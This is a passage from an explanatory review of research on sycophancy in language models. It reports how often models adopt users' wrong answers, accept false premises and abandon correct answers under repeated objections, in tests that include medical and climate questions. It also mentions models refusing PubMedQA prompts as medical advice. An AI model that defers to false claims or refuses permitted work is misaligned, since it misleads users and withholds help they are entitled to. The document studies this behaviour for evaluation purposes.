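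Their main measure is the follow rate, the share of questions on which the model chooses the user's wrong option. The final column below, calculated from their counts, is equivalent to Seo and colleagues' sycophancy rate.

| Model | Correct without the claim | Follow rate | Correct answers that became wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5-1.5B | 44% | 94% | 93% |
| GPT-4 | 72% | 80% | 75% |
| DeepSeek-chat | 81% | 44% | 39% |
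| GPT-4.1 | 78% | 10% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 89% | 11% | 7% |
| GPT-5 | 92% | 4% | 1% |

The follow rate makes the strongest models look more suggestible than they are, because it includes errors they would have made anyway. GPT-5 chose the user's option on 47 questions, but it had chosen the same option on 35 of them without the claim. It abandoned a correct answer for the user's wrong one on seven questions, compared with 698 for GPT-4. GPT-4 also assigned more probability to the user's wrong answers (95% on average) than it had to its own correct ones (87%).

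Çelebi and colleagues compared a user message containing a professional title, a statement of confidence and a specific wrong option with a message that had none of these. They never tested the same claim without the title, so the 80% for GPT-4 does not show how much the title mattered. Seo and colleagues also found that wrong opinions lower accuracy and that firmer ones lower it more. The two sets of results are therefore compatible, and the professional title may have contributed little in both.

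Seo and colleagues think their results differ from earlier findings on authority partly because earlier studies often included questions that look factual but are open to dispute, such as who was the father of physics, on which deferring to an expert may be reasonable. Seo and colleagues were not discussing PARROT, but its results by subject allow a rough test of this explanation. The answer to an elementary mathematics problem isn't open to reasonable dispute, yet GPT-4 chose the user's wrong option on 43% of these questions. It did so on 79% of high-school mathematics questions and 86% of abstract algebra questions, the latter about the same as the 87% for philosophy, so room for dispute can't explain most of this deference.

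The results fit better with an explanation based on how well the model knows the answer. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both had their highest follow rates, 98% and 9%, on Global Facts, a category that Çelebi and colleagues describe as obscure factual knowledge. This matches the effect of difficulty in the other study. But the two studies have no models in common, and one used multiple-choice questions while the other asked for free answers. A proper test would use the same wordings and models on both disputed and undisputed questions.

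In a small follow-up, Çelebi and colleagues removed the answer options and asked three models 100 questions from GPQA, a difficult science benchmark. GPT-5 adopted the user's wrong answer in 14% of cases and GPT-4 in 63%. Even so, GPT-5's accuracy was 58% without the claim and 61% with it, a difference too small to be meaningful with 100 questions.

Some of the improvement in newer models may come from reasoning before they answer. Grok 4 Fast had a follow rate of 33% in its ordinary version and 8% in its reasoning version. Seo and colleagues told their models to answer without reasoning, so their results may overstate how suggestible the same models would be in a product that lets them reason first. Post-training can also help. Çelebi and colleagues compared two small Qwen3.5 models before and after post-training, and the follow rate fell by 13 percentage points in one and 27 in the other.

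### Wrong numbers in a question

When the answer is a number, researchers can control how far the user's claim is from the truth. In the 2025 benchmark *EcoEval*, Lechtenbörger, Pataranutaporn and Maes asked eight commercially deployed models for facts about climate change, then asked again with a wrong number in the question, made by multiplying the true figure by −0.5, 0.5 or 2. For the average concentration of carbon dioxide in 2024, about 422 parts per million, this gives −211, 211 and 844. GPT-4.1 mini graded the replies and labelled a reply sycophantic if it agreed with the wrong number or was closer to it than the model's original answer.

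The models gave sycophantic replies to 11% of the negative numbers, 32% of the halved ones and 19% of the doubled ones. Models are thus more likely to go along with a plausible mistake than an absurd one, and unfortunately people are also more likely to make plausible mistakes. Plausibility may also explain the gap between halving and doubling. For example, doubling the share of the planet's extra heat that the oceans absorbed gives 180%, which a model can reject without knowing the true figure.

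Lechtenbörger and colleagues describe these prompts as expressing the user's belief, but their published examples are only questions of the form "Is it true that...?" If the other prompts have the same form, a number can influence the answer even when the user does not claim it is right. Rephrasing a claim as a question would then offer limited protection if the wrong number stays in. The models differed widely. Llama 4 Scout and GPT-4.1 nano went along with false information in more than half of cases, while Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so least often.

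Yes-or-no questions produced no such effect. When the user stated a wrong belief, three models answered one or two fewer of the 20 questions correctly, two answered one or two more correctly, and three did not change. Claude 4 Sonnet wrongly answered "no" when asked neutrally whether deforestation causes more emissions than all passenger vehicles combined, but it corrected a user who stated the same wrong belief and asked if it was right. With so few questions, these changes could easily be chance. Still, the result suggests that tests of simple true-or-false claims could miss a weakness that appears when the assistant has to supply a figure.

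### Confident users and short answers

In *Phare*, Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues (2025) tested how 17 models respond to conspiracy theories, pseudoscience, urban legends and other false or unsupported claims in English, French and Spanish. They work for Giskard, which sells testing tools for AI systems and has a commercial interest in finding faults. Google DeepMind helped fund the research, which included Google's models. The team has published its code and part of its data, so others can check the results.

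Each model received 227 claims in a tentative form, such as "Could it be true that...", and 353 in a more confident form, such as "I firmly believe that...". Three language models judged the replies, accepting any that rejected the claim, expressed uncertainty or refused to answer. Confident wording made 10 of the 17 models significantly worse at rejecting the claims, by up to 15%. The difference was not significant for any of the three Claude models or the three largest Llama models, although smaller effects could have gone undetected.

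Phare doesn't isolate the effect of confidence, just as PARROT doesn't isolate the effect of authority. Phare's "very confident" messages include claims from a very smart teacher, from friends who are research scientists, and from a user who has spent years studying the subject. All the tentative messages also contain a question, but some of the confident ones don't. Phare's results agree with those of Seo and colleagues on confidence and outside sources, but they can't show which of these two factors had the effect.

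For the second Phare result, the researchers took questions from satirical articles and asked them as if they were serious. When asked which country planned to send elite units to protect French institutions after an election, one model invented a detailed account of an Italian plan. Instructions to answer briefly made 11 of the 17 models significantly worse at resisting this kind of misinformation, by up to 20%. In *Good answers are not necessarily factual answers*, Giskard's own account of the results, Dora (2025) suggests that a good rebuttal needs space to point out the false premise, explain the error and give the correct information.

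Short answers leave less room for error when the question is sound, but if the question contains a mistake, a limit of a few words can leave no room to correct it. Seo and colleagues limited answers to a word or phrase, which may have had the same effect, since it left no room for partial agreement or an explanation of any disagreement.

The models affected by a user's confident tone often differed from those that did worse with short answers. All three Claude models did worse with short answers but showed no significant effect of tone. GPT-4o mini, Qwen 2.5 Max, Gemma 3 27B and the first version of DeepSeek V3 showed the reverse. Fixing one of these problems may therefore not fix the other.

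Giskard later added reasoning models, including GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro. *Phare LLM benchmark V2* (2025) reports that reasoning models were better at rejecting false claims that the user stated explicitly, but no better with leading questions or subtle false premises. This could explain why GPT-5 did well in PARROT, where the user openly asserted a wrong answer, but badly on the Stanford questions, where the error was part of the background. A model can check an explicit claim directly, but it can easily accept a false premise while answering a different question.

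### Current assistants with search

No published study has yet tested current commercial assistants that can search the web on a full range of wordings, with both correct and wrong opinions. Seo and colleagues tested only open-weight models, in English and with a single message. The commercial models in PARROT and EcoEval date from 2025 or earlier, and both teams used developer interfaces rather than the consumer products. Lechtenbörger and colleagues switched off all tools and noticed that the answers differed slightly from those in the web apps.

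Search might give the assistant evidence against a user's mistaken belief, which should help most with the obscure facts on which models were easiest to sway. But if the assistant puts the user's claim into its search query, it may find pages that repeat the claim. The Stanford test shows only that search does not solve the problem of false premises, and it did not vary how sure users sounded or whom they cited. None of these experiments measured how often people state a belief when they ask a question, so their results can't yet be turned into an error rate for everyday use.

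## What happens when a user objects to an answer

In the experiments on claim framing, the user's opinion arrived together with the question. An objection comes later, when the assistant has already answered and must either keep its answer or change it. The FlipFlop experiment by Laban and colleagues was an early test of this. The researchers gave ten models seven classification tasks, in which a model has to choose from a fixed set of labels, and then asked "Are you sure?" On average the models changed 46% of their answers, as Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026) recount in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*

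In FlipFlop, models changed 46% of their answers when asked "Are you sure?", a question that gives no information about the task and so can't justify the changes. Some of the changes were corrections, but *Not One Belief* (2026) notes that the challenge lowered the models' accuracy overall, so they lost more correct answers than they gained. The models are now several generations old, and FlipFlop matters mainly as the starting point for later work that counts corrections and new errors separately.

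### Helpful and harmful flips

The most widely quoted figure on user objections comes from SycEval. Fanous and colleagues tested ChatGPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on mathematics problems and requests for medical advice, and observed what they call sycophantic behaviour in 58.19% of cases. News articles often present this as the rate at which chatbots give in to users. Jacobs writes in *Your AI assistant isn't confused, it just wants to agree with you* that the models changed their answers roughly 60% of the time when users challenged them. The Indian Express' *Why AI chatbots change their answers when you ask ‘Are you sure?’* gives a similar figure and describes this as the default behaviour of models that millions of people use.

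About three in four of those changes left the user with a correct answer. Progressive flips, to a correct answer, made up 43.52% of all cases, and regressive flips, to a wrong one, made up 14.66%. The 58% figure includes both kinds, so it should not be read as the chance of losing a correct answer.

The 14.66% is a share of all cases, including those where the first answer was wrong, so it understates how often models gave up a correct answer. Models replaced an incorrect answer with a correct one in 43.52% of cases. If each case compares one initial answer with one later answer, at most 56.48% of cases started with a correct answer, and the models gave up at least 26% of those (14.66 divided by 56.48). By the same reasoning, they fixed at least 51% of their incorrect answers.

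Objections raised the overall share of correct answers by about 29 percentage points, even though the models changed at least a quarter of their correct answers to wrong ones. This was possible because the models got so many questions wrong at first. Changing answers this readily would do much more harm on questions that the models usually answer correctly.

### How objections change accuracy

Three numbers determine the effect. Let a be the share of answers that are correct before the user objects, r the regressive flip rate (the share of correct answers that become wrong) and k the progressive flip rate (the share of wrong answers that become correct). If the user objects to every answer, then:

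Accuracy after pushback = a(1 − r) + (1 − a)k

The first term is the share of answers that are correct and stay correct, and the second is the share that are wrong and that the assistant fixes. For an assistant with a = 0.80, r = 0.15 and k = 0.20, the result is 0.80 × 0.85 + 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.72. Accuracy falls by eight percentage points, even though the assistant is more likely to fix a wrong answer than to spoil a correct one, because it starts with four times as many correct answers as wrong ones.

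The table keeps r at 0.15 and k at 0.20 and changes only the initial accuracy.

| Correct before the objection | Correct answers lost, per 100 questions | Wrong answers fixed, per 100 questions | Correct after the objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7.5 | 10 | 52.5% |
| 60% | 9 | 8 | 59% |
| 80% | 12 | 4 | 72% |
| 90% | 13.5 | 2 | 78.5% |
| 95% | 14.25 | 1 | 81.75% |

As initial accuracy rises, the loss, a × r, grows and the possible gain, (1 − a) × k, shrinks. The same regressive flip rate therefore makes an accurate assistant lose more correct answers than a poor one. With these rates, objecting to right and wrong answers alike improves accuracy only if initial accuracy is below k / (k + r), or about 57%. For an assistant that is right 95% of the time, k would have to be 19 times r for the gain to equal the loss.

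Pushback also narrows the gap between more and less accurate assistants. In the table, an assistant with 90% accuracy starts ten points ahead of one with 80% but is only 6.5 points ahead after pushback. A developer that improves recall without reducing r will lose part of the improvement whenever users object.

Real users object to only some answers, and they may object more often to wrong ones. If a user challenges a share u of the correct answers and a share w of the wrong ones, the formula becomes a(1 − ur) + (1 − a)wk. If the user of the 80% assistant challenges a tenth of its correct answers and half of its wrong ones, accuracy rises slightly, to 80.8%. For accuracy to stay at 80%, the user has to be three times as likely to challenge a wrong answer as a correct one. With the 95% assistant, the user has to be about 14 times as likely, which is hard for someone who is looking up the fact.

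None of the experiments in this section measured u or w. They show how models respond to objections that researchers wrote, but the effect on actual users also depends on how well they choose when to object.

### Bare objections and named answers

Some objections supply a different answer, such as "No, it was Grant", while others, such as "Are you sure?", leave the model to find one. Gupta and colleagues found that the early and late objections compared in SycEval also differed in this way, so the comparison did not isolate the effect of timing.

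SycEval tested in-context objections, which followed the model's answer in the same conversation, and preemptive objections, which came before the model had answered. Fanous and colleagues reported more sycophancy with preemptive objections (61.75%) than with in-context ones (56.52%). Both kinds came in four strengths, starting with a bare objection and adding in turn a claim of expertise, a made-up justification and a fake citation.

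At the two weaker strengths, the in-context message was essentially "I think you are wrong are you sure?" and named no alternative answer. The preemptive message had to name one, because there was no earlier answer for the user to reject. Gupta and colleagues therefore wrote an in-context objection that also names an answer. Comparing it with the original in-context message shows the effect of naming an answer, and comparing it with the preemptive message shows the effect of timing.

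They tested three small open-weight models with between 3 and 8 billion parameters and measured the follow rate, the share of replies that match the answer the user asserts, whether that answer is right or wrong. The table gives the changes in percentage points. A negative number in the last column means the model followed the user less often when the objection came first, the opposite of SycEval's result.

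| Model | Question format | Effect of naming an answer | Effect of objecting before the model answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Multiple choice | +45.7 | −14.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Multiple choice | +48.9 | −33.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | Multiple choice | +14.1 | +20.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Free answer | +26.8 | −14.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | Free answer | +15.1 | +5.7 (not significant) |

The timing result reversed in three of the five conditions. It did not reverse for Qwen3-4B in either format, so the effect of the order of events seems to vary by model. Naming an answer raised the follow rate in every condition.

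The free-answer test with Llama, which used SycEval's questions and objections, shows that the effect comes from naming an answer. Doing so raised the follow rate by 49.5 points for the simplest objection and by 47.5 points when the user also claimed expertise. At the two stronger levels, where SycEval's original messages already named an answer, the difference was only a few points and not significant.

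Part of the increase may come from how the follow rate is measured. A model asked only "are you sure?" can abandon a correct answer for any of several wrong ones, only one of which matches the answer the researchers had in mind. Naming that answer directs the change toward it, even if the model would have changed its answer anyway. The follow rate also includes corrections, so a rise is not entirely harmful. When Llama-3.1-8B had made a mistake and the user then named the correct answer, the model adopted it more than 95% of the time.

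The audit doesn't affect SycEval's separate counts of helpful and harmful flips, but it casts doubt on SycEval's finding about timing. Gupta and colleagues don't try to recalculate the original figures, because SycEval tested large commercial models and they tested small open ones. *Not One Belief*, which separates the user's disagreement from the answer the user proposes, supports the naming effect. For short factual answers, the proposed answer accounted for almost all of the effect. This fits the results on claim framing, where even a mild "I think the answer is X" lowered accuracy when X was wrong.

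A bare objection such as "are you sure?" can follow a correct answer or a wrong one, so both r and k apply. When the user names an alternative, the outcome depends largely on whether that alternative is right. In the audit, the simulated user proposed a wrong answer whenever the model had been right and the correct answer whenever it had been wrong. This design measures both kinds of flip efficiently, but real users don't behave that way. A user with a mistaken belief will press the same wrong answer whatever the assistant says first.

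#### Small changes to the test

Formatting instructions can also change how often a model gives up a correct answer. Researchers often tell the model to answer briefly or to give only a letter, because replies in a fixed form are easier to grade automatically. When Gupta and colleagues moved such an instruction from the objection to the original question, Qwen2.5-3B gave up its correct answers 19.0 points more often and Qwen3-4B 7.8 points less often across the same 36 questions. The sample was small and the two versions of the instruction were worded slightly differently, but the difference between the models was statistically significant. A ranking of models by how often they give in could therefore depend partly on where researchers put a formatting instruction.

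Test results also depend on how many replies are collected. Models choose words partly at random, so the same objection can succeed in one conversation and fail in the next. Gupta and colleagues collected 20 replies for each question and version of the message. Users receive a randomly drawn reply, so if a model gives up an answer in a fifth of its replies, about a fifth of the users who object will see it cave. A test that records only the most likely reply, which is to keep the answer, would show no caving.

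### Repeated objections in medical conversations

A user may object to an answer more than once. In *The Doctor Will Agree With You Now*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested ten commercial models with four objections in a row. The first expressed mild confusion or asked for clarification, the second repeated the user's view or raised a related misconception, the third gave a personal or anecdotal counterexample, and the fourth questioned the AI's credibility. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote the objections to suit each conversation and judged whether the tested model had changed its position.

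The researchers asked each model to propose a diagnosis for each of 897 case reports and to answer yes, no or maybe to 1,000 questions from PubMedQA, a collection based on the abstracts of biomedical papers. The table gives the percentage of initial answers that each model kept after one objection and after all four, as well as its initial accuracy on PubMedQA.

| Model | Diagnosis kept after one objection | Diagnosis kept after four | PubMedQA: correct at first | PubMedQA: answer kept after one objection | PubMedQA: answer kept after four |
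|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.2% | 81.3% | 75.2% | 89.7% | 49.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.1% | 91.9% | 70.9% | 88.6% | 35.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98.9% | 94.2% | 72.1% | 83.5% | 38.5% |
| GPT-5 | 93.0% | 83.3% | 70.9% | 62.0% | 17.4% |
| o4-mini | 93.4% | 83.8% | 73.0% | 63.9% | 14.8% |
| o3-mini | 98.3% | 85.3% | 64.9% | 59.0% | 12.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 84.3% | 48.8% | 40.0% | 55.0% | 8.7% |
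| GPT-4o | 73.6% | 38.6% | 58.7% | 44.8% | 7.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44.1% | 16.1% | 53.4% | 53.4% | 15.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41.2% | 4.7% | 66.8% | 53.9% | 14.3% |

The two Claude models changed more than half of their diagnoses after the first objection, which is hard to defend because the confused user had only asked for an explanation and given no reason to change the diagnosis. Google's models and OpenAI's reasoning models generally changed the most diagnoses at the third objection, when the user brought up a personal example. Such an example is weak evidence, but it may still be relevant in a medical conversation, so not every change at that stage is clearly sycophantic. Kim and colleagues count all changes as sycophantic, whether or not the original answer was right.

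#### Right and wrong answers under pressure

PubMedQA has an answer key, so the researchers could separate correct answers from incorrect ones. After four objections, the five OpenAI models had changed 88% to 98% of their correct answers but 68% to 87% of their incorrect ones. GPT-5 changed 88.4% of its correct answers and 68.4% of its incorrect ones.

These rates greatly reduce accuracy. GPT-5 answered 70.9% of the questions correctly at first but kept only 11.6% of those answers, or about 8 per 100 questions. It also changed about 20 wrong answers per 100 questions, though some of those changes must have been to the other wrong option, since each question had three options. Unless the model later returned to answers it had abandoned, its accuracy after four objections was at most 28%, below the 33% expected from random choice.

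Kim and colleagues conclude that models are "paradoxically more confident in defending wrong answers", but part of the gap may have a simpler explanation. They also observed that models tended to answer "maybe" and stay with it. Because "maybe" already expresses some uncertainty, a doubtful user has less to contradict. If many of the wrong initial answers were "maybe", models would keep wrong answers more often even without particular confidence in them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not fit the pattern. It was more likely to keep its correct answers than its incorrect ones, although it gave up most of both.

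The models also look much less stable on PubMedQA than on the diagnoses, which Kim and colleagues take to mean that models are easier to persuade when the question is clear. But the two tests define a change differently. A new diagnosis counted as a change only if it contradicted the original, so a model could add a second possibility without being marked as changing its answer. On PubMedQA, moving from "yes" to "maybe" counted as a full change. This difference in scoring probably explains some of the gap between the two halves of the table.

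The system prompt may have pushed the results the other way, because during the objections it told each model to be a "consistent" assistant, which most products would not do. The researchers also had to rewrite the PubMedQA prompts for the Claude models, which had refused the original prompts as requests for medical advice. On that test, comparisons between models from different companies are therefore less reliable than comparisons between models from the same company.

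These results contrast sharply with those from PARROT, where a supposed professional asserted a wrong answer along with the question. GPT-5 abandoned only about 1% of its correct answers there, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 about 7%. On PubMedQA, GPT-5 changed 38% of all its answers after one mild objection. The two tests used different questions and messages, so timing alone may not explain the gap. Still, a model that rejects a confident falsehood in the first message can evidently change its answers often when a user doubts them afterward.

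The wording of a reply was a poor guide to whether a model would keep its answer. All the models used phrases such as "You raise a valid point". Kim and colleagues noticed that the Gemini models tended to acknowledge the concern and then maintain their position, while the Claude models tended to acknowledge it and then build on it, often giving up their original answer. The researchers formed this impression from reading the conversations and did not measure the pattern.

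### Repeating a falsehood

Kim and colleagues record only the first time a model changes its answer, so the share of answers kept cannot rise from one objection to the next, and their measure misses any model that gives in and later recovers. Researchers at the University of Arizona found that in long conversations in which the user kept making the same false statement, some models alternated between accepting and rejecting it, which the researchers call "reverberation".

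The University of Arizona's press release on the work, *Study*, lists seven models, none of them recent: three from OpenAI (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and the older GPT-3.5), Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and Meta's Llama-3-70B. Hedrih (2026) reports in *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* that the models affirmed the repeated falsehood in 0.08% to 12.3% of their responses. GPT-3.5 was the most vulnerable and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the least. All seven did worse on obscure topics, as the models in the claim-framing study did on harder questions.

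These rates are lower than those in the medical study, but the two are not directly comparable. The Arizona figure is a share of individual responses, while Kim and colleagues count a whole conversation as a failure if the model changes its answer once. If each reply were independent, a model that affirms a falsehood in 12.3% of its responses would do so at least once in about 73% of ten-reply conversations. Real replies are not independent, but a low rate per response can still mean a high rate per conversation. Some of the Arizona statements were also obviously false, such as the claim that a square has five sides, whereas a medical diagnosis leaves much more room for doubt.

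DeepSeek-R1 appeared to be the easiest model to persuade with increasingly argumentative messages, but the University of Arizona attributes this mostly to sarcastic replies that the researchers could not interpret reliably. Sarcastic agreement isn't evidence that the user's argument changed the model's answer. According to the university's release, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 also corrected their errors 100% of the time when given a second opportunity. This perfect progressive flip rate does not show whether the same opportunity would lead the models to change correct answers.

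A user may also change a model's answer by continuing to object. Researchers from the University of Cincinnati and Texas A&M presented work at EMNLP, a conference on language technology, in which repeated pushback led chatbots to endorse obvious falsehoods such as a flat Earth. TWiT.tv's *Will AI Tell You When You're Wrong?* (2026) quotes Tianyu Jiang of Cincinnati as saying that models reject a crazy idea at first but give up after "a few turns". In a preprint by Jiang and colleagues, a second AI played a stubborn and mistaken user for up to 25 turns, and the model had yielded in more conversations by the later checkpoints. TWiT.tv doesn't name the models or give a rate, so its account is evidence that the effect exists but not of how large it is.

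### Fifteen models on climate facts

UNESCO and University College London tested how models respond to pushback on climate change, where the main facts are settled. Their report, launched in November 2026 at the COP31 climate summit, covers 33 models, 15 of which were included in the pushback experiment. The models had to judge common misconceptions, including the claim that carbon dioxide is not the main driver of climate change.

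According to the Russian news report *ИИ теряет до 35% точности, если пользователь спорит о климате* (2026), the user first claimed to be a climate scientist, a policy adviser or a climate sceptic, and this alone did not change the models' accuracy. The user then confidently disputed the answers and offered counterarguments. The finding about roles agrees with the claim-framing study, in which a user's stated expertise also made almost no difference.

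Heath (2026), in *AI models are easy to pressure into giving false climate information*, reports that accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points when users disagreed. If the models started at about 90%, their usual score on neutral questions in the report, they lost more than a third of their correct answers but kept most of them. Heath also writes that all 15 models eventually gave in and confirmed false statements. This is consistent with the drop in accuracy, because a model counts as giving in even if it does so on only some claims.

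The report's most quotable finding has caused more confusion. In the passage that Hindustan Times' *Most AI models abandon climate facts at 1st sign of user pushback* quotes, the models "pivoted at the very first sign" of mild disagreement eight times out of ten. The news accounts give this figure three different denominators:

- Hindustan Times takes it as a share of all mild objections, so that models abandoned correct facts eight times out of ten.
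- TechCentral.ie's *UNESCO study finds AI models abandon climate science when challenged* takes it as a share of models, so that eight out of ten changed their responses.
- IBTimes UK's *All 15 AI Models Eventually Agreed with False Climate Claims When Challenged* takes it as a share of the changes, so that eight out of ten changes to a wrong answer came at the first mild objection.

The interpretation in IBTimes UK fits the other numbers best. If models with 90% accuracy gave up eight in ten of their correct answers at the first objection, accuracy would drop by about 72 points, more than twice the reported fall. That interpretation also matches the Russian account, in which most models that changed an answer did so after the first objection, a simple "I don't think that's right".

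On that reading, most of the damage came before the user had offered any argument, which bears on whether the changes were sycophantic. Hindustan Times reports that the researchers also used plausible-sounding fabrications about climate science. A model that accepts a fabricated finding has been deceived, which is a real weakness but different from giving way to bare disagreement. The first mild objection mostly tests whether a model gives way to disagreement alone, while the later rounds of the dispute test both weaknesses at once.

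The news accounts do not name the 15 models, so the study can't show how current assistants compare. It does suggest that the usefulness of an objection depends on the kind of question. When asked to judge the combined effect of two climate policies, the models were right 33.8% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing, so a user risks almost nothing by disputing such an answer. On textbook climate facts, however, an indiscriminate objection is far more likely to remove a correct answer than to fix a mistake.

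### Results for newer assistants

The newest models in the medical study date from late 2025, and the Arizona and SycEval models are older. Newer models in the medical study did not always keep more of their answers after objections. GPT-5 kept 83% of its diagnoses after four objections, while the older GPT-4o kept 39%. But Gemini 3 Pro kept fewer diagnoses than Gemini 2.5 Flash (81% compared with 94%), although it kept more of its PubMedQA answers.

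According to TWiT.tv, the University of Cincinnati says that AI companies have made substantial changes to address sycophancy since its researchers did their study. Mikah Sargent, who presents a programme for the outlet, tested this on GPT-6 in November 2026, using the High thinking setting and temporary chats without his saved memories. In one chat, he asked for the capital of Australia, and ChatGPT answered Canberra. He objected three times. He asked "Are you sure?", then named Sydney, then said he was frustrated and wanted it to admit he was right. In another chat, he insisted that 51 is a prime number, although it is 3 times 17. ChatGPT kept to the correct answer through all six objections.

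This result is encouraging but very weak evidence. A model that gave up a correct answer in one conversation out of five would still pass both of these chats 64% of the time. The questions were also easy, and the earlier experiments found that models yield most on facts they are less likely to know, so whether the newest assistants still yield on harder questions remains open. Sargent never tested a wrong first answer, so we can't tell from these chats whether GPT-6 has learned to distinguish good objections from bad ones or just resists all objections more.

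Sargent's third test suggests that a model can also soften its answer when a user objects, without reversing it. He described a quarrel between two friends and asked which of them was more in the wrong. TWiT.tv reports that ChatGPT chose the same person whichever friend appeared to be asking. After two objections that added no facts, it still blamed that person, "though only slightly". A judgement of blame cannot be checked against a correct answer, so this is not a factual error. On a factual question, though, a test that counts only reversed answers would score the same kind of softening as a success, even if it left the user doubting a correct answer.

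## When an assistant should change its answer, and whether its confidence can guide it

Whether an assistant should change its answer when a user objects depends on how likely the answer was to be right before the objection and how much evidence the objection provides about whether the answer is right.

### How much an objection should count

An objection is evidence of a mistake if users object more often to wrong answers than to right ones. Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect. The odds are the probability that the answer is right divided by the probability that it is wrong, and an objection changes them as follows:

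Odds after = odds before × (share of right answers users object to / share of wrong answers users object to)

Suppose the assistant is 90% sure of an answer, or odds of 9 to 1, and users object to 60% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones. An objection multiplies the odds by 20/60, which lowers them to 3 to 1, or 75%, so the assistant should keep its answer but express less confidence. If it had started at 60%, it would fall to 33% and should reconsider. If users objected equally often to right and wrong answers, an objection would not be evidence either way. Repeating an objection also adds little, because a user who has objected once is likely to do so again whether or not the answer is right.

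A bare objection lowers confidence in the answer without favouring any alternative. Say the assistant gives 2% to each of five alternatives. After the objection above, each has only 5%. Suppose instead that the user names one of them, and that users name this alternative 40% of the time when it is right but 2% of the time when it is wrong. Its probability rises to 29%, and that of the assistant's own answer falls to 65%. The assistant then has good reason to check its answer, but not yet to switch. If the alternative were a popular misconception that 20% of users named even when it was wrong, its probability would reach only 4%. A named answer should therefore count for more when people rarely give it by mistake.

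The same reasoning applies to a cited source. On a question with two possible answers, an assistant should switch only when the source's accuracy exceeds its own confidence. If it is 90% sure and a source with 70% accuracy disagrees, its confidence should fall to 79%, but if the source is right 95% of the time, it should switch. This assumes that the source gives the answer the user says it does. Users can misremember or invent citations, and SycEval used invented ones, so a page that the assistant can open is better evidence than a user's report of it.

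Real conversations don't come with these percentages. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, therefore treat Bayes' rule as a standard for judging changes, not as a description of how models work. They also judge a change by the evidence available at the time, since good evidence sometimes points to a wrong answer and an unsupported claim is sometimes true. *BASIL* (2025) uses the same idea to measure sycophancy without an answer key, by comparing a model's change in belief with the change Bayes' rule would justify.

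### Why a model can be both stubborn and easily swayed

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, compared models with this standard. They asked Google's Gemma 3 12B 2,000 two-option questions about the latitude of cities. They then told it that another language model, a fictitious one with a stated accuracy of between 50% and 100%, had agreed or disagreed, or they hid that model's answer. Gemma could see its own first answer in half of the conditions, and "xx" replaced it in the rest. The researchers measured confidence from the probabilities that Gemma assigned to the options, after adjusting them to match its accuracy.

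Gemma changed 32.5% of its answers when it could not see them and 13.1% when it could. When an adviser disagreed, it changed 85.0% and 39.2%, respectively. Seeing its answer also raised its confidence by about 21 percentage points, although the answer contained no new information. The effect disappeared when the researchers attributed the visible answer to another model. Simple copying can't explain the effect, because in an easy task of identifying the even number, Gemma changed 8.8% of its own visible answers but 74.5% of the wrong answers that the researchers had substituted for them.

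Gemma also gave disagreement too much weight. When its first answer was hidden, opposing advice lowered its confidence 2.58 times as much as Bayes' rule would justify, while supporting advice raised it about 1.1 times as much as justified. An adviser with 50% accuracy is no better than a coin toss on these questions and should change nothing, but Gemma switched more often than not when its initial confidence was below 77%. With an adviser with 60% accuracy, that threshold rose to 92%, although Gemma should have switched only when it was less than 60% sure.

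The same model can thus be both stubborn and easily swayed, because seeing its own earlier answer raises its confidence too much and any disagreement lowers it too much. When both were present, the errors partly cancelled, and confidence ended about 9 points above the Bayesian level on average. When the earlier answer was hidden, opposing advice left confidence 30 points below that level. In a chat, the model's earlier answer is normally still in its input, so both errors apply when a user objects. Which error is larger probably varies by model, which could help explain why Gupta and colleagues found that the timing of an objection had opposite effects on different models.

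The advice came from another model, so a tendency to agree with users can't fully explain these results. GPT-4o also showed both errors. But a two-option question with advice of a stated accuracy is very different from an ordinary chat, and the models are now old.

### Credible sources and rejected corrections

Shapira and colleagues tested newer models, GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna and Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, on difficult multiple-choice questions. They added a claim that supported a wrong option and varied its source. The models followed experts, reference works and lookup tools more often than users, and followed a source more often as its stated accuracy rose. When a user and a credible source supported different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually sided with the source. These changes were in the right direction, though their sizes may not have been right.

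The models went along with a user's false claim about as often when only an independent grader would see the reply as when the user would see it, so the user's approval seemed to matter little. But they followed unsupported claims from the user more often than the same claims from a neutral third party.

In another test, half of the questions were ones the model had initially got wrong, and on these the user or source suggested the correct answer.

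| Model | Adopted the user's suggestion | Adopted a credible source's suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 21% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 78% | 98% |

Opus 5 looks much less sycophantic, but it also rejected many correct suggestions. Half of the suggestions were correct, so even if it accepted no false ones, it rejected 46% of the correct ones from credible sources. By the same arithmetic, Sonnet 5 accepted at least 56% of the users' false suggestions. Sonnet 5's high acceptance rate for credible sources is easier to defend, since following a trustworthy source can be reasonable even when the source is wrong.

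A model that weighs evidence well should respond very differently to an unsupported claim and a well-supported one. The gap was only 6 points for Opus 5 and 20 for Sonnet 5. Opus 5 may have been surer of its answers, which would justify some resistance, but a test that measured only agreement with false claims would have counted all of its resistance as an improvement. The open-weight models in the claim-framing study also resisted correct claims. When the user stated the right answer to questions these models had missed, they still answered 47% of them wrongly.

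### What repairs a wrong answer

A user who suspects a mistake but doesn't know the answer can only ask again, start over or object without naming an alternative. In *Not One Belief*, Duc-Vinh Tran tested how well such messages work. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, answered 119 of 200 trivia questions correctly. Tran then varied only the user's second message.

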